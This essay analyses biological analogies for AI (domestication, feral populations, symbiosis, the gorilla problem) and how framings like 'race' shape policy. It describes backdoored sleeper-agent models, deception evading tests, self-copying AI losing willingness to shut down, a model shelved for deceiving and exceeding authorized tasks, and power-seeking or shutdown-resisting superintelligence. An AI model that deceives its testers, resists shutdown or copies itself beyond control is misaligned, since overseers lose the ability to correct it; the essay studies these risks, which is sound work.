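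Breeders could miss rare failures without causing much harm, because a dog meets few people and bites only one at a time. A dog that bit someone in one encounter in a million would almost certainly never bite anyone. Suppose an AI model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. A developer that tests it in 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model then has 100 million conversations a day, it will do something dangerous about 100 times a day.

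AI developers also have an advantage over Darwin's breeders, because they can record everything that happens inside a model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defense, so for now developers still have to select mainly on behavior.

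### Can deception defeat the selector?

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues warn that AI systems already show skill at deception and can keep "hidden triggers" despite ordinary safety measures. Boudry complains that they give no reference. In one relevant study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. The models still did this after standard safety training. Because the researchers planted the trigger deliberately, the study shows that a hidden fault can survive selection, but not that one will arise by itself.

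Boudry thinks apparent deception in current models is mostly storytelling. The models learned from text by people who lie, so they produce lies where a story calls for them, just as they declare love in a romance. Real deception, in his view, serves the deceiver's interests. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive, but its genes spread because the trick works. He argues that a deployed language model gets no such benefit, because its future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

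This is difficult to reconcile with his argument that deception makes a model less fit, since developers retrain models that deceive and select against the habit in later releases. If so, a model's future does depend on how well it deceives. A model whose deception goes undetected avoids retraining, and its successors may inherit the habit.

Weeds have evolved under this kind of pressure. For centuries, farmers in Asia pulled barnyard grass out of their rice fields by hand. The plants that looked most like rice escaped more often, and some populations now closely resemble young rice. The grass has no intentions, and the farmers caused the resemblance without meaning to, by removing every plant they recognized. Spengler and colleagues mention that some weeds that mimic crops eventually became crops themselves.

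*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models a similar process in populations of AI models. Each belief in the simulation has a test score and a true value, which is the effect it would really have. Because the tests select for the score, a harmful belief that scores slightly better than a helpful one has the advantage, and repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs through a whole population.

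Nobody has shown that this is happening to real AI systems. Boudry is right that a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive models to outcompete honest ones over many generations. But Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI power over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that AI could use this power to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce.

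### What would happen to docility if AI went feral?

Unlike wild animals, feral animals have ancestors that lived under human control. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, though many have done so anyway. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, so feral AI may not be far beyond current technology.

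Müller and colleagues have asked whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 was first detected. Boudry replied that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people have always controlled AI's reproduction. Müller and colleagues say he misread the comparison, which was about acting in time on known dangers. Boudry's point about history is still useful, because feral AI would start out with whatever docility its developers had given it.

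How long the docility lasted would depend on how much it reduced copying. A polite tone might survive for a long time, because politeness hardly slows copying. Willingness to shut down on request would probably disappear first, since every copy that obeyed would be gone. Suppose one copy in a million ignores such requests and, as a result, produces 10% more copies per generation than the rest. Its descendants would make up half the population after about 145 generations, which would take less than five months if the AI copied itself once a day.

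Boudry's estimate of thousands of generations may still be right for a complex drive such as a desire for dominance, which would need many separate changes. But a population can become hard to switch off long before any of its members desire power.

### Does trained obedience hold?

Boudry cites evidence that successive models score better on alignment tests, which he calls "domestication working as advertised." Later events give him some support. Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

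This looks like what a careful breeder does with an aggressive puppy. The company accepted a delay in a very competitive market, which is hard to reconcile with the view that competition leaves developers no choice. But OpenAI had presumably tried to train the model to be honest, and reportedly got one that deceived more. The progress Boudry describes is therefore unsteady and depends on tests that catch the failures.

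In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They tested older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training the model on cases like those in the test improved its score, but it did no better in separate audits of its behavior. Training it to advise people about ethical dilemmas was more effective. Its own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero, even though the people it advised, not the model, faced the dilemmas in training. Training on stories about AI behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

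The result fits the domestication view in one respect, since people changed the model's behavior in the direction they wanted, even in situations unlike the training. But the more obvious method failed, and a developer who used that test to choose among models could easily have picked one that had learned little beyond how to pass it.

Lindsey is less encouraging in the December update, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

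Breeding for tameness seems to have changed more than the foxes' response to the experimenters. After 12 generations, their blood levels of stress hormones were little more than half those of unselected farm foxes. These hormones influence an animal's reactions to many kinds of threat, so a fox that is less afraid of an experimenter's hand will probably be less afraid of other people too. AI training may also change something general, as the training in giving advice seems to have done, but it may only teach the model how to respond to a certain kind of question.

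The success of animal breeding is weak evidence that AI will stay obedient. Better evidence would come from testing models in situations their developers did not train for, especially long tasks with little supervision. It would also help to check whether obedience survives when someone else trains the model further. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them, which makes its training easier to undo than thousands of years of dog breeding.

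### Is AI domesticating people?

Samuel Butler thought machines would eventually keep people the way people keep horses and dogs, and the economics writer Noah Smith has recently suggested that humans may end up as AI's pets. The archaeologist David Rindos made a similar claim about crops, writing that we could equally well say that plants chose humans to protect and spread them. Spengler and colleagues point out that maize, wheat and soybeans have led people to transform nearly every ecosystem on Earth for the plants' benefit.

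Müller and colleagues apply the idea to AI by asking who controlled whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry finds this way of talking redundant. It is simpler to say that people like floppy ears and breed dogs that have them than to say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people by producing floppy ears. That is a fair reply to the claim that sugar beet controls anyone, but it doesn't settle whether breeding has changed people, which domestication would require.

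Even after thousands of years of farming, there is little evidence that human genes have adapted to it. Spengler and colleagues say that most of the leading examples of such adaptation have come into doubt in recent years. One of the few clear cases left is that some farming populations produce more amylase, an enzyme in saliva that digests starch. Spengler and colleagues also ask whether anyone thinks people have coevolved with chocolate or cats.

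AI has not domesticated people either, if domestication requires control over reproduction. Dating apps influence who meets whom, but no AI system or company chooses which people may have children in order to produce a certain kind of person. Darwin thought people had rarely done this to each other, and never for long. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* explains that humans can still count as domesticated if it is enough for them to evolve in response to surroundings they made themselves, without anyone choosing who breeds. AI is now part of those surroundings, but it is too recent to have had a measurable effect on human genes.

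The claim that people are being domesticated is more plausible if companies, not the AI, are doing it. A company that designs an app to hold people's attention, and then sells that attention to advertisers, secures a steady supply of something it wants, as a dairy farmer does. But it does this by changing the habits of people who are already alive, which biologists would call taming rather than domestication.

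A domesticated population keeps its inherited traits even if its keepers leave, while taming has to start again with each generation. Reliance on chatbots is like taming in that children are not born with it. They would have to pick it up from parents, schools and employers, who could choose not to pass it on.

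## What happens to these analogies when one side is much more powerful?

Very unequal relations are common in biology, so biological comparisons could still apply if AI becomes far more powerful than people. A dairy farmer, for example, decides when a cow breeds, what it eats and when it dies, and the cow has no comparable say over the farmer. A partnership or an arms race seems to need more evenly matched sides than this. Some unequal relations also turn out much better for the weaker side than others.

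Power also has several parts, which don't always go together. Four of them can be checked separately:

- who can end the relation
- who depends on whom
- who can predict what the other will do
- who controls the other's reproduction

The farmer is ahead of any single cow on all four counts, but a farmer whose whole income comes from milk depends heavily on the herd.

### Three unequal relations

Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, which usually have thousands of genes. Human mitochondria keep only 37. Many of the others moved to the cell's nucleus, which now supplies most of the proteins that mitochondria need, including those that copy their DNA. Mitochondria therefore can't leave or reproduce on their own. But the cell needs them too, and the partnership has lasted more than a billion years. According to *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, when organisms merge, the parts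 usually give up much of their autonomy and come to reproduce only if the whole does.

Large mammals did much worse. Most of the largest land mammals of Australia and the Americas, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out after people arrived. Researchers still argue about how much was due to hunting and how much to a changing climate. Where hunting was the cause, nobody had to intend the result. If births would increase a population by 4% a year and hunters kill 5%, the population shrinks by 1% a year, and a million animals become 100 in about 900 years. A hunter would see the herds shrink by only about a quarter in a human generation.

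Domestic animals are an intermediate case. According to Boudry and Friederich, people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals on Earth. Cattle are a great success by number of descendants, evolution's usual measure, but they have almost no control over their lives. Their numbers also depend on people continuing to want what they provide. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors, trucks and cars had taken over their work. Samuel Butler thought people could live comfortably serving machines as horses served people, but he was writing in 1863, when people still relied on horses for work.

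Dependence explains much of the difference between these outcomes. Mitochondria are safe because cells have no substitute for them. Hunters could eat something else and farmers could replace draft animals with tractors, so those animals were less secure. Control over reproduction has more effect on the survivors' traits, and cattle are docile because people controlled which ones bred. We can't infer much about welfare from either kind of power, since a farmer can need chickens and still treat them badly.

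### How humans and AI compare in late 2026

| Kind of power | Who is ahead now | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the relation | People, for models that companies run; nobody can recall weights that are already public | AI that keeps running outside human control, or that essential services can't do without |
| Dependence | People, because AI needs them much more than they need it | Power stations, chip factories and repair crews that work without people, or a loss of the skills people need to manage without AI |
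| Prediction | Neither side clearly | AI that reliably recognizes tests, or better tools for reading a model's internal activity |
| Reproduction | People, almost entirely | AI that copies itself outside tests or chooses its own successors |

Dependence is the most lopsided of the four. If every AI system stopped working tomorrow, some services would fail and many companies would lose money, but most people would manage. AI depends on people to keep the power stations running, so it would stop too if everyone stopped working, probably within weeks.

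Some skeptics argue that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply its energy, chips and data centers, so people would have several chances to stop it and could always turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell disagrees. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article based on his book *Human Compatible*, he argues that a superintelligent system would foresee an attempt to switch it off and take steps to prevent it. He compares saying that we can just switch it off to saying that we can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares.

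The skeptics' argument applies fairly well to today's systems, and Russell's applies to systems that can plan around their operators, so the two are compatible. People have an advantage now, but they may not keep it. That advantage is also of little use to organizations that depend too heavily on AI to switch it off, like the hospital that has lost its skills.

### The gorilla problem

Russell's best-known argument about unequal power compares people to gorillas. The two lineages split only about 10 million years ago, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide to do. Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and asks whether people could keep their autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the reasoning behind it:

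1. Intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species.
2. People will build systems with superhuman intelligence.
3. People will therefore have to keep power, permanently, over something more powerful than they are.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls arguments of this kind "suggestive, but far from airtight". Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A single person without education or tools might even do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human dominance may owe as much to culture, technology and large groups as to intelligence. This weakens the first step of the argument, but it may not help people much, because AI systems can also work in groups and use technology.

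Another objection is that people can choose much of what goes into an AI system, whereas gorillas had no influence over what humans became. Gorillas and humans both evolved by blind selection. Boudry thinks a desire for dominance comes only from long blind selection or deliberate programming. If so, AI need not have that desire.

This difference in origin matters only if it gives AI goals that conflict less with human interests. People threaten gorillas by hunting them and clearing their forests for farms and mines. Losing a forest harms gorillas just as much whether the people clearing it got their desires from evolution or from somewhere else. Developers could choose AI goals that conflict less with human interests, but only as far as training works, which is still uncertain.

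AI's different origin also removes some reasons for optimism. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that developers shape AI by gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of a model's weights. Even if they trained AI in the environment where humans evolved, they shouldn't expect the same results. If that is right, we can't assume that AI will share human sympathy or the human desire for dominance.

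Carlsmith agrees that the ability to steer AI is the most important difference from the chimpanzees' case, and so sets out six premises about power-seeking AI rather than relying on the comparison. These include that such AI will be feasible to build, hard to align and able to disempower people permanently. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% in May 2022.

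### Does the danger require hostility?

People who clear forests where gorillas live rarely hate gorillas. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that whether AI will "hate humanity" is the wrong question. More resources and continued operation may help a system succeed at whatever task it has, so it may act to get them even if it wants neither for its own sake. Russell makes the same point about shutdown, which prevents a machine from achieving almost any objective. Conflict requires only a capable system whose objective leaves out something people care about.

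Most people who worry about AI seem to accept that it could harm humans without disliking them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Twelve speakers used the chain that ends with misaligned superintelligence eliminating humanity. In that chain, AI pursues its own objectives, needs resources to do so and displaces people, none of which requires it to dislike them.

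Such an AI would still differ from an ordinary accident. Carlsmith contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. An AI that planned to gain power would work against the people trying to contain it, whatever it felt about them.

Indifference and superior ability are not enough to predict disaster, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a capable AI may not seek power, depending on the system and its constraints. Even an AI that wanted more resources might have reasons to leave people some of theirs. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that is stronger than people and decides whether to trade with them or steal from them. In this model, if there are several such AIs and people can move between them, an AI that takes too much loses its future income. Even if people are trapped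 with one AI, it takes only some of what they produce.

Suppose people would produce 100 units if the AI took nothing, and one unit less for each percent of their output it takes. If it takes half, they produce 50 units and it gets 25. If it takes 90%, they produce only 10 and it gets 9. Taking half gets the AI the most, so a selfish AI would stop there.

But now suppose that the AI could produce 30 units by itself with the land and energy that those people use. It would do better by pushing them off the land. In the first case people are like livestock, and in the second they are more like the gorillas. The AI is equally strong and indifferent in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether it gets more from people than it could produce without them using the same resources.

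A weaker species can also do well without being useful. House mice breed quickly and can live on scraps, so they live among people who would like to be rid of them. People are more like mammoths in that they breed slowly and need a lot of land.

### Who predicts whom?

*Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution* (Loewith, 2025) proposes that the kind of relation two parties form, its balance of power and its stability all depend on how well each party can predict the other. People have generally predicted the animals they domesticate, the plants they eat and the tools they make better than these could predict people. AI may be the first partner that predicts people better than people can predict it.

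Loewith sorts prediction into degrees, from following fixed rules up to a speculative ability to read minds. A graph with human ability on one axis and AI ability on the other can then show past and possible future relations between the two. Humans currently have the advantage, but the two sides might become equal, or AI might come to predict people better than people predict AI.

The idea is useful for comparing relations between two parties that plan. A chess player or negotiator who knows what the other side will do next has a large advantage. In *Why They Disagree*, four speakers similarly argued that a much more intelligent entity could model, predict and exploit people.

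But it claims too much as an account of biological relations in general. The chytrid fungus can't predict anything, yet it devastated the frogs. Antikythera, a research program on computation, raises a similar case in its summary of Loewith's project, asking how wheat, which has no mind, has influenced human evolution. Prediction also gives little power to people who can't act on it, as when meteorologists forecast a hurricane days ahead but can't stop it.

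Today humans and AI systems each have some advantages in predicting the other. Developers can give the same model the same question thousands of times, change one word and try again, and record everything that happens inside it, which nobody can do with a person. But large language models are first trained to predict human writing, and recommenders learn from the choices of millions of users. The picture-guessing experiment also showed that people are bad at noticing how AI influences them.

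The balance between humans and AI depends on which people we mean. An engineer with access to a model's weights and conversation records can predict its behavior far better than a user who sees only one chat window. The engineer's company may also be able to predict that user's behavior quite well.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The horses lost their place in the economy although no tractor ever planned it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how something comparable could happen to people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

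1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them on course deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. AI also pursues existing incentives more effectively, including those that are bad for people.
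5. Losses in one system spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change laws.
6. People could end up unable to influence outcomes or, in the worst case, to meet their basic needs.

This can happen even if every AI system does the job it was given, as companies replace their staff because their competitors have done so.

The argument about states has a partial precedent in governments that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite these "rentier states" as examples of governments that can be less responsive to citizens. They expect AI to reduce governments' dependence on citizens further by replacing soldiers and police officers as well as taxpayers. Even a dictator now needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse.

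Wages have been people's main protection in the economy. Companies produce what people want largely because people earn money to spend. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labor had received about 60% of US national output for more than a century, and consumer spending made up about 70% of that output. Without wages, an economy could keep growing while producing less and less for people, who might be housed and fed "much like cattle in an industrial farm".

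Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about culture that resembles the one about parasites sparing their hosts. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it would tend to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can keep an idea in circulation, it can survive without thriving human followers, much as the chytrid fungus can survive without the frogs it kills. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so the example supports only part of the argument.

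Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario leaves out resistance. The scenario's feedback loops all make matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without strikes, protest movements or serious political conflict. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it.

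The scenario can fairly be criticized as a forecast because people, unlike horses, can see what is happening, own the machines and pass laws about them. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That may happen, but it is not inevitable.

But resistance is most likely to succeed while people's work is still needed. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and a mass protest works partly because the police may refuse to break it up. Both become less effective as AI takes over these jobs.

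Delay can also make some remedies risky. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely on those payments instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them. They suggest tracking the shift, for example by measuring AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

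### Which humans?

Treating humanity as one party is misleading in any of these comparisons. Most people have never affected a gorilla. Some clear forests or hunt, while others work as rangers to protect the remaining gorillas.

Control over AI is also very uneven. Jedlička writes that seven large US technology companies and a few other corporations control leading AI research, with support from investors and government agencies, while China's government puts vast resources into its own effort. Russell warns that companies, elites or countries may try to hoard the most capable systems.

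People therefore differ widely in how much they have of each of the four kinds of power. The managers of an AI company can retire a model, decide what its successor will be like and study records of how people use it. A subscriber can cancel, but someone whose job application an AI system rejects can do none of these things and may not know that AI was involved. The advantage in reproduction that the table gives to people belongs to a few thousand employees and the executives they report to.

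Averages can hide losses to most people. Suppose that 100 people earn 10 units each, and one of them owns an AI system that adds 200 units to the owner's income and takes 1 unit from each of the other 99. Total income rises from 1,000 to 1,101. If we treat humanity as a single partner, this counts as a mutualism, although 99 of the 100 people are worse off.

Some people could use AI to dominate others, but Kulveit and colleagues think that even those at the top could lose control. If companies that let AI make decisions outperform those that insist on human oversight, executives will face pressure to delegate more and more. They could keep their titles and shares while gradually losing influence over what their companies do.

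## How do these framings change the policies people favour?

A comparison between AI and an animal can be persuasive without being a good argument, and vice versa. Psychologists can measure persuasion by giving people the same facts in different words and asking what they would do. But these experiments can't show whether a policy follows from the comparison, because that depends on facts about AI.

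### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that metaphors affect policy preferences concerns crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. People wanted to find the source of the virus and stop its spread, but to hunt down the beast and cage or kill it.

The researchers then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mostly proposed reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor was the part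 of the report that influenced them most.

Four further experiments tested when this happens:

- A single word was enough. When the reports differed only in "beast" or "virus", 71% and 54% of people proposed enforcement.
- Merely thinking of the word was not enough. People who gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus", then read a report with no such metaphor, made the same proposals in both groups.
- The metaphor also influenced what people wanted to know. Of those who read about a beast, 40% chose to look into the police or prisons, against 22% of those who read about a virus.
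- This last effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that people use an early metaphor to interpret whatever they read next. If people also look for information that fits the metaphor, its influence could grow over time.

Some readers may reasonably have taken the reporter's "beast" as a hint that the crimes were especially vicious, but neither word is evidence about whether more police would reduce crime in Addison. The students had the same figures, so any difference in their proposals caused by the metaphor had no basis in the facts.

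### How large is the effect?

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" had pushed people toward enforcement or "virus" had pushed them away from it. The crime report also contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which fit both metaphors and might have reinforced them. Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that called crime a "problem", and versions without the extra phrases.

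They ran four experiments, one with 253 Dutch participants and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans, and found no effect of the metaphor. In the largest, enforcement was the first choice of 53% of those who read about crime described as a beast, 55% for a virus and 56% for a problem. Reading about crime at all made more difference than the metaphor did. In the two experiments that also asked for people's preferences beforehand, people favoured enforcement more after reading the report, whichever version they read.

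The students in 2011 wrote their own proposals, while Steen and colleagues' participants ranked five policies from a list. That difference can't fully explain the conflicting results, because *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) also found an effect using a list. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reported that opinion on crime had since shifted but the metaphors still had some influence.

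Larger collections of evidence suggest that political metaphors influence people, but usually only a little. Across 91 experiments from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants, metaphorical framings moved people 0.11 standard deviations further than literal ones. If half of a population supported a policy, that shift would raise support to about 54%. Changing a few words moved people by only 0.04 standard deviations, or less than two percentage points. Texts built around a comparison, such as reports that treat an election as a contest of strategy, moved them by 0.22, or about nine points. The framings had no clear effect on what people intended to do.

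The 18-point gap in the first crime experiment is therefore unusually large for a change of a few phrases, even given that it compares two opposed metaphors rather than a metaphor with neutral language.

An older analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, also found a small average effect, with a correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change. The correlation was highest, at 0.42, when a single new metaphor appeared early in a message about a familiar subject. Comparing AI to a feral animal is new to most people, but how AI works is not a familiar subject, so it is hard to say which figure better predicts the comparison's effect. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude that framing is powerful but its effects are "not inevitable", because people can reframe an issue for themselves.

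### What researchers have tested for AI

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on the idea of an AI race, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told American respondents that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three messages:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
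- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. This message quoted Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all of humanity. This message quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Only the message with the Musk quotation clearly changed people's preferences. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, according to GovAI. The Hawking message included a warning about the same war but had no clear effect, so the speaker or the appeal to humanity may explain the difference.

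This experiment tested arguments about a race but not the effect of the word "race" itself, because all participants, including those who got no further message, first read that an arms race was beginning.

The answers also suggest that the framing doesn't commit people to one policy. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if that made the race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. People's answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.05).

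A more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested wording directly. It involved 815 Americans, of whom 718 read seven or eight pages about either chatbot technology or recommenders. Depending on the version, they read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors.

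The evidence favored no effect of the humanlike wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The remaining 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterward they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Even in this group, the result was inconclusive for views on whether people might lose control of AI.

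So what a text claims about AI may matter more than its style. But the study could easily have missed a small effect of wording. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, an experimenter who compares two groups needs roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people in each. With about 360 people per group, as Hou and colleagues had, d is about 0.2. An effect of 0.11, the average for political metaphors, would require about 1,300 people per group, and an effect of 0.04 would require 9,800.

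No published experiment seems to have tested whether calling AI a symbiont, a domesticated animal or a feral one changes the policies people support. Researchers could test this by giving several thousand people the same facts about AI, worded either in those terms or in neutral ones, and then asking about specific rules. Until someone does, claims that "symbiosis" makes people complacent or that "feral" frightens them are guesses. The results on wording suggest that the labels alone will have little effect, and that a whole argument built around one of them might have more.

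*From tools to thieves* (2025) takes another approach, asking people for their own metaphors. This can reveal attitudes that ordinary survey questions miss, but it doesn't show what causes them. Someone who calls AI a thief may distrust it because of the metaphor, or may have chosen the metaphor because they already distrusted it.

### From metaphor to law

A metaphor can also influence policy without changing public opinion. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, describes five stages at which metaphors matter, from a technology's development to the response of legislators and courts. A government that thinks of AI as a weapon will probably put defense officials in charge of it, while one that thinks of it as a consumer product will turn to a consumer agency.

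Maas also collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five categories by the aspect of AI they emphasize (Making Science Public, *AI metaphor studies an overview*, 2025). According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas considers terms such as "critical strategic asset", "generally enabling technology" and "agent" neither strictly right nor strictly wrong. Each draws attention to something different, so policymakers should choose among them with care.

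That is good advice for broad labels, but biological framings often imply predictions that can be wrong. A policy based on such a framing depends on facts that people can check.

| Framing | Policy it suggests | What it leaves out of view | What must be true for the policy to make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between countries | Build faster and regulate less | Harm that reaches the winner too, and possible agreements | The leader gains a lasting advantage and can control what it builds |
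| Evolutionary arms race | Keep improving tests and safeguards | Bargains between the people who build AI | Variants that evade control leave more copies |
| Mutualism | Encourage people to use AI | Who gets the gains | Users are better off than they would be without AI, and can leave if that changes |
| Parasitism | Limit exposure, for example by age | Benefits, and differences between users | Users are worse off on balance and can't protect themselves individually |
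| Domestication | Rely on developers and customers to select safe AI, and hold them responsible | Traits that tests miss, and models that anyone can modify | Those who control copying want safe traits and can recognize them |
| Feral AI | Prevent AI from copying itself | Misuse, and dangers from a single system | AI can copy itself and spread without human help |

Several of these conditions can hold at once. A chatbot may benefit most of its users and harm a minority, while criminals modify a public copy of the same model. A government would then have no reason to apply one framing to everything. It could reasonably encourage most people to use the chatbot, protect the minority and restrict self-copying agents.

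### From "race" to "pace"

The race framing has been the most visible in recent policy. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, opens by describing a race for global dominance, which it compares to the space race. The plan calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centers and exports of American AI to allies. It also supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so racing language doesn't rule out work on safety.

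AI companies had promoted this framing for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement to the new president with the message "America Must Win the AI War."

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents the use of the race framing as an argument against regulation. It quotes one statement that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Once AI leadership becomes a matter of national survival, legislators find it hard to discuss the costs and benefits of a particular rule. But this doesn't show that the framing caused the policy. Companies that opposed regulation for commercial reasons would have had reason to use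 the race story whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

Critics object to the story of an AI race for its inaccuracy and its effects. In 2018 the researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of talking about a race separately from the risks of an actual one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) cites them on the temptation for powerful actors to see AI as a race and neglect dangers they can only deal with together. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race a "most dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites that work and suggests that some promoters of the story probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat from China. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that the language of a race can deepen mistrust between the two countries when they most need to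 cooperate.

The race framing can make itself true in a way that most biological framings can't. Calling AI a parasite doesn't make it one, but a country that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too. Suppose that each country gains 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gains 3, and one that holds back alone gains nothing. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, a country should hold back when

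4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), or equivalently q > 2/3

A country that puts q, the chance that its rival will hold back, at 70% will hold back too. If talk of a race lowers that estimate to 60%, it will race, although neither country's interests have changed. Talk can change the decision in this way only if both countries would rather hold back together than race alone. If a country is better off racing whatever its rival does, reassurance won't persuade it to hold back.

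In 2026 many people in the industry began to talk about pacing AI instead. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

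"Race" and "pace" are both running metaphors that focus on speed. In the Action Plan, a rival sets the speed and the main danger is falling behind, whereas the calls for pacing assume that people can choose the speed and that the main danger is moving faster than they can check what they have built. The pacing framing also holds only if rivals can verify that the others are slowing down, or if the leader is far enough ahead to wait.

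People can switch between framings or combine them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that the United States has to lead in AI, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The two positions are compatible if a leading country can use its lead to gain time.

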